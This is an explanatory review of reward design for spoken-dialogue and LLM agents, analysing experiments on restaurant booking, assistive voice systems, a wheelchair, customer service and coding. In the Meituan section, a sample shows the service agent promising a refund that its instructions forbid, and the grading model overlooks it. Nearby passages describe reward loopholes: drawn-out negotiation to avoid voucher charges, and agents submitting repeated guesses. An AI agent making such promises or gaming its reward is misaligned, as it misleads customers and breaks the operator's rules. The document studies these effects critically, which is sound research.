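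Some direct evidence of repeated questions comes from another study, which used the customary bonus rather than a large one. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained a system for finding restaurants in Cambridge on telephone calls from people they had recruited online. In one call, after 387 training dialogues, the caller asks for expensive European food. The system repeats its greeting, then asks for the price range three times, although the caller says "expensive" again after the second time. It eventually offers a restaurant, and the call counts as a success.

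If the system loses a point for each of its turns before the goodbye, the call earns 20 − 7 = 13. Without the second greeting and the two repeated questions, it would have earned 16, so the reward discouraged the repetition only slightly. The system was still learning, and with more training it might have stopped repeating itself.

### An estimate of satisfaction as the reward

To make calls like that one score badly, Ultes and colleagues replaced success with an estimate of the user's satisfaction. Experts had rated 200 calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh, giving a rating after every turn from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). A program learned to predict these ratings from 16 measures, including the recogniser's confidence and the number of repeated questions. If q is the predicted rating at the end of a dialogue with T turns, the reward is

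R = 5(q − 1) − T.

One step on the rating scale therefore changes the reward as much as five turns do. The program rated the repetitive call 1, so the call receives −7 instead of 13. Another successful call, with six system turns and a rating of 4, receives 9 under this reward and 14 under the success reward.

Unlike PARADISE, this method doesn't need a questionnaire after every call or any information about whether the task succeeded. That is useful with real callers because the system can't look up their goals. The next table compares policies trained on the two rewards in simulation with a 15% error rate. The last two columns show scores for both, calculated as 20 × the success rate minus the number of turns.

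| Domain | Success: trained on success | Success: trained on satisfaction | Score: trained on success | Score: trained on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 86% | 85% | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Cambridge hotels | 79% | 66% | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 58% | 65% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| San Francisco hotels | 71% | 67% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Televisions | 85% | 78% | 10.2 | 9.7 |
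| Laptops | 59% | 63% | 2.8 | 5.9 |

For laptops and San Francisco restaurants, training on satisfaction gave much better results even when scored with the success reward, mainly because the dialogues were shorter. This is further evidence that learners often fall short of the best policy for the 20-to-1 reward, at least after 1,000 training dialogues. For Cambridge hotels, however, the success rate fell by 13 percentage points. The satisfaction estimate contains no information about the user's goal, so a smooth conversation that ends with the wrong hotel can still score well.

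Estimated satisfaction rose in every domain, but this is weak evidence because the program that estimated it also supplied the training reward. In the more informative test with real callers, policies trained on estimated satisfaction succeeded about as often as policies trained on success, repeated themselves less, and received slightly higher ratings from the callers. There were only two policies for each reward.

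In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, Ultes (2020) kept the same formula but improved the estimate with a neural network that reads the whole sequence of turns. On new dialogues, the network identified 54% of ratings correctly, averaged across the five levels, compared with 44% for the older program. It was within one step of the right rating 94% of the time, up from 86%. Ultes considered one-step errors unimportant, but each one changes the reward as much as five turns do. Policies trained with the new estimate had higher estimated satisfaction than policies trained on success, and similar success rates.

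### Which actions the weights changed

Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, combined the two rewards to avoid losing successes. They returned to the older program because the neural network's estimates became much worse when users behaved differently from the bus callers. With a weight w on success, the reward was

R = w × 20S + (1 − w) × 5(q − 1) − T,

where S is 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failure. A second version, which they called gated, gave credit for satisfaction only if the dialogue succeeded. They trained multi-objective policies for Cambridge restaurants with an error rate of 15% and simulated users who volunteered less information than usual.

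| Weight on success | Success | Estimated satisfaction | Success, gated | Estimated satisfaction, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 2.58 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2.50 | 85% | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.34 | 88% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 87% | 2.31 |

Ultes and Maier chose a weight of 0.6 as a good compromise. Average length stayed between 7.4 and 7.9 turns throughout. The gated version appears to give higher satisfaction, but the bottom row is a reason for caution. All the weight there is on success, which makes the two rewards identical, yet the results differ by 3 percentage points in success and 0.35 in satisfaction. Those gaps must come from chance or from what the policies learned under the other weights.

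Chance strongly affected the results. With the gated reward and a weight of 0.3, the five training runs produced success rates from 77% to 91%, a range twice the 7-point difference between the averages for weights of 0 and 1. A designer who trained only one policy for each weight could easily mistake a lucky run for a better reward.

Ultes and Maier also examined the policies' actions directly. For each of the three slots (food, area and price range), they varied the system's belief in its value from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, while each of the other two slots was either completely unknown or certain. They recorded what each policy did in all 3 × 21 × 4 = 252 situations.

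With the gated reward, policies trained with all the weight on satisfaction took the same action as those trained with all the weight on success in 69% of situations. Most of the differences involved grounding. Policies trained mainly on satisfaction asked the user to confirm a value, while those trained mainly on success asked for the slot again. The policies offered a restaurant in nearly the same situations whatever the weights, so the weights had little effect on how early the system made an offer.

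Ultes and Maier concluded that proper grounding makes users more satisfied. The way the program measures repetition may also partly explain the result. It counts a question as repeated if the system asked the same one on the previous turn. Asking "What kind of food?" twice in a row would count, but following it with "You're looking for Italian food?" would not. Confirming could therefore raise the estimated rating even if real users found it just as tedious as a repeated question. The study used only simulated users, so it can't show whether confirming makes real users more satisfied.

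### Tuning the weights to save time

A designer can also choose a practical goal and search for weights that achieve it. *Understanding User State and Preferences for Robust Spoken Dialog Systems* (Li, 2012) did this for a voice assistant at The Boston Home, a residence for adults with multiple sclerosis and similar conditions. The assistant could give the time, the weather, menus and activity schedules, and make phone calls. The recogniser often misunderstood many residents' speech.

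Li's goal was to minimise the time it took to do what the user wanted. A question took an estimated 5 seconds, showing the wrong weather forecast 15, and making the wrong phone call 50. For each set of weights, Li calculated a policy, ran 10,000 simulated dialogues and measured the average time. The search began with a coarse grid and then made small adjustments around the best results. One of the best sets brought the average below 9.6 seconds:

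| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doing what the user wanted | +21 |
| Doing something else | −71 |
| Asking the user to repeat | −9 |
| Asking to confirm the right request | −1 |
| Asking to confirm the wrong request | −23 |
| Ending the dialogue | −15 |

Li's planning method assumed that the system would know the user's goal for certain after one more turn, so only the immediate rewards in the table affected the system's choice. If the system's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 21p − 71(1 − p) for acting, −p − 23(1 − p) for confirming, and −9 for asking the user to repeat. The system should therefore ask the user to repeat when p is below about 64%, act when it is above about 69%, and confirm only in between. With Li's initial weights, it would have confirmed when p was between 50% and a little over 80%.

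Some of the other fast policies never confirmed. If the system guesses wrong, asking for confirmation uses up a turn and the system still doesn't know what the user wants, whereas asking the user to repeat often gets the answer immediately. Skipping confirmation therefore suited Li's goal. Someone who found a wrong phone call embarrassing, and not just slow, might want a different policy.

Li also tried using the estimated times as the reward, but this worked no better. This may be because the planning method ignores how much the system is likely to learn from each question. The tuned weights could partly compensate for that flaw, much as a larger bonus seems to have compensated for incomplete learning in the Cambridge experiments. Repeated searches also produced slightly different weights with very similar times, so there was no single correct set.

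In *Probabilistic Dialogue Modeling for Speech-Enabled Assistive Technology* (Li, Glass and colleagues, 2013), seven residents completed an average of 17.4 out of 20 tasks with a belief-based assistant and 13.1 with a simpler system that asked them to repeat anything it recognized with low confidence. The simpler system didn't maintain a belief state and never asked users to confirm, so the test doesn't show whether tuning the weights helped.

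### Asking users how many questions they want

The right weights may also differ between users. Doshi and Roy (2007), in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, built a voice-controlled wheelchair that learned how much questioning its user would tolerate. It treated the user's preferences as hidden and kept a belief about them, as it did for the user's destination.

In one version, the user scored every action, and the wheelchair updated its belief about the rewards. Scoring was tiring, and the wheelchair had to make mistakes to learn how much the user minded them. In another version, the wheelchair asked hypothetical questions, such as whether it should still confirm a destination if it was 90% certain. If the user said yes, the wheelchair ruled out every set of rewards under which the best policy would be to drive off without confirming.

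Doshi and Roy tested this in simulation with four possible sets of rewards. A correct journey earned 100 points, an open question lost 5 and a correct confirmation lost 1. A wrong journey lost either 100 or 500, and a wrong confirmation lost either 5 or 10. The hypothetical questions helped most with harsh users, whom the wheelchair could avoid annoying, and made little difference with forgiving users.

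Doshi and Roy had to choose such extreme values because less extreme rewards changed the best policy fairly little. This need not contradict Paek's warning about sensitivity, because behaviour can stay the same over a wide range of weights and then change abruptly, as in the date-filling task.

A large increase in the penalty for a wrong journey can have little effect on when the wheelchair should confirm a destination. Suppose a wrong confirmation loses 10 points, and the wheelchair then needs one open question and one correct confirmation to reach the right place. Without discounting, if a wrong journey loses 100 points, the wheelchair should confirm any destination that is less than 99.5% certain. If a wrong journey loses 500 points, the threshold rises only to 99.8%.

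The penalty for a wrong confirmation had much more influence. With a penalty of 5, guessing a destination never loses more points than asking an open question, so the wheelchair can list places until the user says yes. With a penalty of 10, guessing loses fewer points on average only when the guess is at least 56% likely to be right.

A volunteer who tried the real wheelchair said it should list options when it didn't know where to go, agreeing to be asked more questions without knowing how many there would be. The wheelchair soon suggested the right office, but it didn't understand when the volunteer replied "No, I mean yes." It then suggested three wrong places before returning to the right one.

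## A customer-service agent charged for long dialogues and compensation

A large language model, trained on an enormous collection of text, can hold a sensible conversation before it receives any reward. A service agent built on one already helps some of its customers when reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't have to discover success by chance, as the movie-booking agents did. But it can still learn to concede too much or ask too little if the reward favors this.

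Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained a customer-service agent at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, with penalties for long dialogues and compensation. The agent handled complaints about late, damaged, missing or wrong orders. It could talk to customers and issue one voucher per conversation, but it couldn't give refunds or send another meal. Gao and colleagues use the term "false successes" for problems solved through needless compensation or a drawn-out dialogue. An ordinary success rate counts these the same as problems solved with a quick explanation.

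### A price for vouchers but not for turns

The reward for each of the agent's turns has three terms:

Reward = final satisfaction + turn score − λ × voucher

The simulated customer gives the satisfaction score at the end of the dialogue, and every turn receives equal credit for it. A second language model gives the turn score. It checks whether the reply suits the customer and the stage of the conversation, is concise and factual, and follows the company's rules, and it marks each point 0, 0.5 or 1. The last term applies only to turns in which the agent issues a voucher. During training, the agent holds four dialogues from each starting point, and training makes replies that score above average more likely.

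Each voucher the agent issues reduces its reward by λ. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and λ is 0.5. Ignoring the turn score, issuing a voucher then increases the reward only if it raises satisfaction by more than two steps.

Gao and colleagues didn't choose λ by hand. They set a budget, which allowed vouchers in 30% of dialogues, and let a controller adjust the price during training. If e is the current voucher rate minus the budget, the update is

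λ ← λ + K₁e + K₂Σe + K₃Δe.

The three added terms respond to the current overspending, the total so far and the latest change. K₁, K₂ and K₃ are fixed, and λ stays between 0 and 5. The designer still has to choose a number, but a share of dialogues is much easier to judge than an abstract weight.

The reward has no turn penalty, even though the definition of false successes includes drawn-out dialogues, but other features discourage long conversations. The second language model gives no credit for the stage of the conversation if the agent gets stuck in apologies or redundant questions, the simulated customers can lose patience, and the number of turns is limited (to 15 in one part of the paper and 10 in another). Still, if five more turns of negotiation avoid a voucher without lowering satisfaction or the turn scores, the agent escapes the compensation penalty and loses no other reward.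 It could therefore replace false successes that rely on compensation with drawn-out ones. Gao and colleagues don't report the average dialogue length, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### Customers who want a refund

The simulated customers came from 43 profiles based on records of real complaints. Each profile describes how a customer communicates, how readily they give information, how they handle conflict and how stable their emotions are. The simulator combines a profile with a demand: a full refund and nothing else, a refund if possible, any compensation, or just an acknowledgement of the problem.

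One language model played the customers in training and another played them in the tests. Young and colleagues had recommended using separate simulators to train and test older systems. Each test used 80 customers and ran three times. The next table gives the results for the harder group, in which most customers insisted on a full refund.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Dialogues with a voucher |
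|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained for this task | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to copy good examples | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the reward | 3.05 | 27.5% |

The agent trained on the reward satisfied customers best and issued the fewest vouchers. LongCat-Flash compensated nearly everyone and still scored only 2.18, so vouchers did little for customers who wanted a refund. The comparison of voucher rates is a little unfair to the general-purpose models, because the instructions that Gao and colleagues print include a request to control costs but omit the 30% budget.

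The trained agent also had a "dialogue finish rate" of 100%, but this measures only whether it used the required output format and never issued a second voucher. For a stricter measure of success, Gao and colleagues tested it on simulated shop and airline tasks, where a program checks the final database and whether the agent passed on the necessary information. The agent trained on the reward succeeded in 47.4% of shop tasks and 28.0% of airline tasks, compared with 43.9% and 20.0% for the agent that copied examples. Training on food complaints evidently didn't damage its ability to complete other tasks.

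### Removing the charge

Gao and colleagues removed or changed parts of the reward for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. These results are also for the harder customers.

| Training | Satisfaction | Dialogues with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Copying good examples | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Turn scores only | 2.42 | 41.2% |
| Satisfaction and turn scores, no voucher charge | 2.60 | 38.8% |
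| All three terms, fixed voucher charge | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| All three terms, adjustable voucher charge | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The charge reduced the voucher rate by 8 percentage points, from 38.8% to 30.8%, which is a small part of the total fall from 77.5%. Even without the charge, the turn score discouraged the agent from offering a voucher before it had enough information.

Satisfaction was slightly higher with the charge than without it, which is odd because the charge discourages the agent from offering something customers might like. The difference is only 0.14, though, and may be due to chance, since the score varied by about 0.10 between test runs.

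The fixed charge was too high for this budget, so the agent gave out fewer vouchers than it could have. A lower fixed charge might have worked as well as the adjustable one, but someone would have had to find it. The controller can also follow a different budget. With a target of 20%, the voucher rate settled near that level in training, although Gao and colleagues don't report how satisfied those customers were.

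A budget for the average dialogue doesn't determine which customers should get a voucher. The charge is the same for a customer with a ruined meal as for one who is merely persistent, so only the other two terms can distinguish them. In one sample dialogue, a customer sends a photo of a cold crepe and says they opened it ten minutes after delivery. The agent thanks them and promises to tell the restaurant. It offers a voucher only when the customer asks what can be done about the order, so a customer who had accepted the thanks and left would have received nothing.

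In another sample, the agent makes a concession that carries no charge. A customer calls the food terrible, refuses to send a photo and demands a refund. The agent eventually says it will start the refund process immediately. Its instructions say that it can't give refunds and mustn't promise what it can't deliver. The language model that graded the dialogue still gave it 12 out of 12 for logic, even though the marking scheme deducts a point for promising a refund. Gao and colleagues present this dialogue as an example of good behaviour. One sample can't show how often the agent made such promises, but charging only for vouchers gives it a reason to pacify customers with promises that commit the company to something else.

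### Fewer steps at Amazon

Two years earlier, Curuksu did penalize long dialogues in *Policy optimization to align the fidelity and efficiency of reasoning agents*. The assistant, built at Amazon Web Services, had to work out which of six things a user wanted, such as a pizza or a dentist, and ask for the right details. At each step it could guess the user's intent, ask for clarification, or ask for a slot.

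| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right intent | +5 |
| Wrong intent | −5 |
| Asking what the user means | 0 |
| Asking for a slot the task needs | +5 |
| Asking for any other slot | −5 |
| Every step | −1 |

With equal weights on these rewards, a clarifying question loses 1 point and a wrong guess loses 6. If we ignore slots and assume that either a question or a wrong guess reveals the intent, the assistant should ask whenever its best guess is less than 83% likely to be right, so the reward didn't favor wild guesses. It also encouraged combining questions, because asking what the user meant and requesting a useful slot in the same step earned 4 points. The trained assistant sometimes did this.

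Curuksu reports that after training, the assistant found the right intent in fewer than two steps in over 99% of sampled dialogues. The detailed results are slightly weaker. In the last 5,000 of 30,000 training dialogues, 99% succeeded, and the average number of steps ranged from 1.0 to 2.3 depending on the intent. In the first 5,000, 68% succeeded, and the average was more than four steps. The improvement came from a policy learning the task from scratch, rather than from a competent agent becoming more efficient. The language model only converted the user's words into numbers for this separate policy to act on. The policy could learn from scratch because even a random guess among six intents is right about one time in six.

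Some requests were deliberately ambiguous, but Curuksu doesn't report a separate success rate for them in this experiment or say how often the assistant asked for clarification. The simulated user had only five phrasings for each intent, and the same 30 phrasings appeared in training and in the final results, so the assistant could have memorised many of them. When the assistant asked for clarification, the simulator picked another phrasing at random, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant could ask a useful question and understand the answer.

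Another experiment did start with a competent model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which had to choose the right tool for each of six requests. Curuksu left the model unchanged but showed it a running total of the rewards for each phrasing, with 1 point for a right tool and −1 for a wrong one. At first the model never asked for clarification, even though two of the requests were nearly indistinguishable. The right tool was a calculator if the user asked for the result of "the mathematical expression" 5 plus 5 plus 10, but a code interpreter if the user called it just "the expression".

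After ten rounds, the model asked for clarification almost only on the two most confusing requests. Their total rewards were still negative, at −1.6 and −2.0, while the other four requests had totals between 5.0 and 9.4. These totals include early mistakes, so they don't measure the model's final accuracy. But the model did much worse on the requests that needed clarification than its high average success suggests.

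### Charging only for bad questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized agents' questions according to how much trouble they gave the user. The agents had to find the parts of a program that needed changing to fix a software problem. The researchers shortened the problem descriptions from an average of 194 words to 11, and a simulated user kept the full version.

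A question counted as easy if the full description contained the answer. The agent lost 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would have required extra work from the user, such as inspecting the code. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy. The reward also included up to 1 point for the task and a term for following the user's preferences, such as asking only one question at a time. Sun and colleagues tried three versions of the question penalty in preliminary experiments.

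| Reward for questions | Questions per dialogue | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed about 96% of the bad questions, but they also removed 70% of the good ones, which carried no penalty. An agent can't always tell beforehand whether a question will be easy to answer. A question with a 50% chance of giving the user extra work has an expected penalty of 0.25, so it is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by at least a quarter of the maximum. The small bonus brought back some of the good questions. Sun and colleagues don't report task scores for these three versions, so it isn't clear whether the lost questions mattered.

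In the main experiment, the agent trained with the question term had a task score of 56.3 out of 100, and 75.6% of its dialogues required little effort from the user. Without the term, the figures were 53.4 and 37.8%. Penalizing bad questions therefore made the agent much less bothersome without making it less accurate. An agent couldn't get a good effort score by never asking questions, because answering a vague request wrongly without asking anything counted as high effort. After training, the agent asked at least one question in every dialogue that began with a vague request, up from half before training.

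Sun and colleagues also tested the agent with 33 people who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of conversations, and people thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. They rated the agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before this training. But it solved hardly any more of their problems (71% compared with 70%), and some people complained that its questions were too general or that it kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

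### When a tiny penalty is enough

*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that relied too much on the user. In one task, the agent had to work out a hidden formula by trying different inputs, and it could submit answers for the user to check. Agents trained only for success often stopped investigating and submitted one guess after another.

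Yao and colleagues first penalized every submission. This reduced the number of submissions but could also lower the success rate. They then penalized the agent only for submitting twice in a row without gathering information in between, and added a penalty for using up its text allowance on long reasoning. They also trained the agent on examples of careful planning. With this training but neither of the new penalties, the agent used 38% of its actions for submissions and succeeded on 72% of problems. The next table shows the effect of different penalties for repeated submissions when a right answer earned 1 point.

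| Charge for a repeated submission | Problems solved | Submissions as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 73% | 24% |
| 0.002 | 69% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 67% | 21% |

Increasing the charge tenfold changed behaviour only a little, but even the smallest charge seems to have had a large effect. By the break-even formula, though, the smallest charge should deter only submissions that add less than 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success.

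The training method probably explains this, though Yao and colleagues don't discuss it. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and four of them include one repeated submission. With a charge of 0.0005, the returns are 0 and −0.0005, which become about +1 and −1 after rescaling. A charge of 0.005 gives about the same values. When every attempt has the same result, the agent can learn only from the charge, and its size hardly matters. Because of this rescaling, which older methods such as Q-learning don't use, a designer can't predict from the break-even gain alone how an agent trained this way will respond to a small penalty.

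### A language model that couldn't yet do the job

Some agents built on language models start out incompetent. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to control a simulated household robot. When a user asked for "the cup" in a home with several cups, for example, the robot had to find them, ask which one the user meant and deliver it.

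Trained with a reward of 10 points for success and −0.01 for each step, the robot never succeeded and never asked a question. The step penalty was only a thousandth of the success bonus, so lowering it would hardly have helped. When the robot also received points for useful questions and for intermediate steps such as picking up the right cup, it succeeded in 89.8% of tests in unfamiliar rooms.

Ramrakhya and colleagues then varied how many questions the robot could ask before being penalized for each additional one, from the minimum needed for the task to four more than that. Robots with a larger allowance succeeded more often but also asked more questions.
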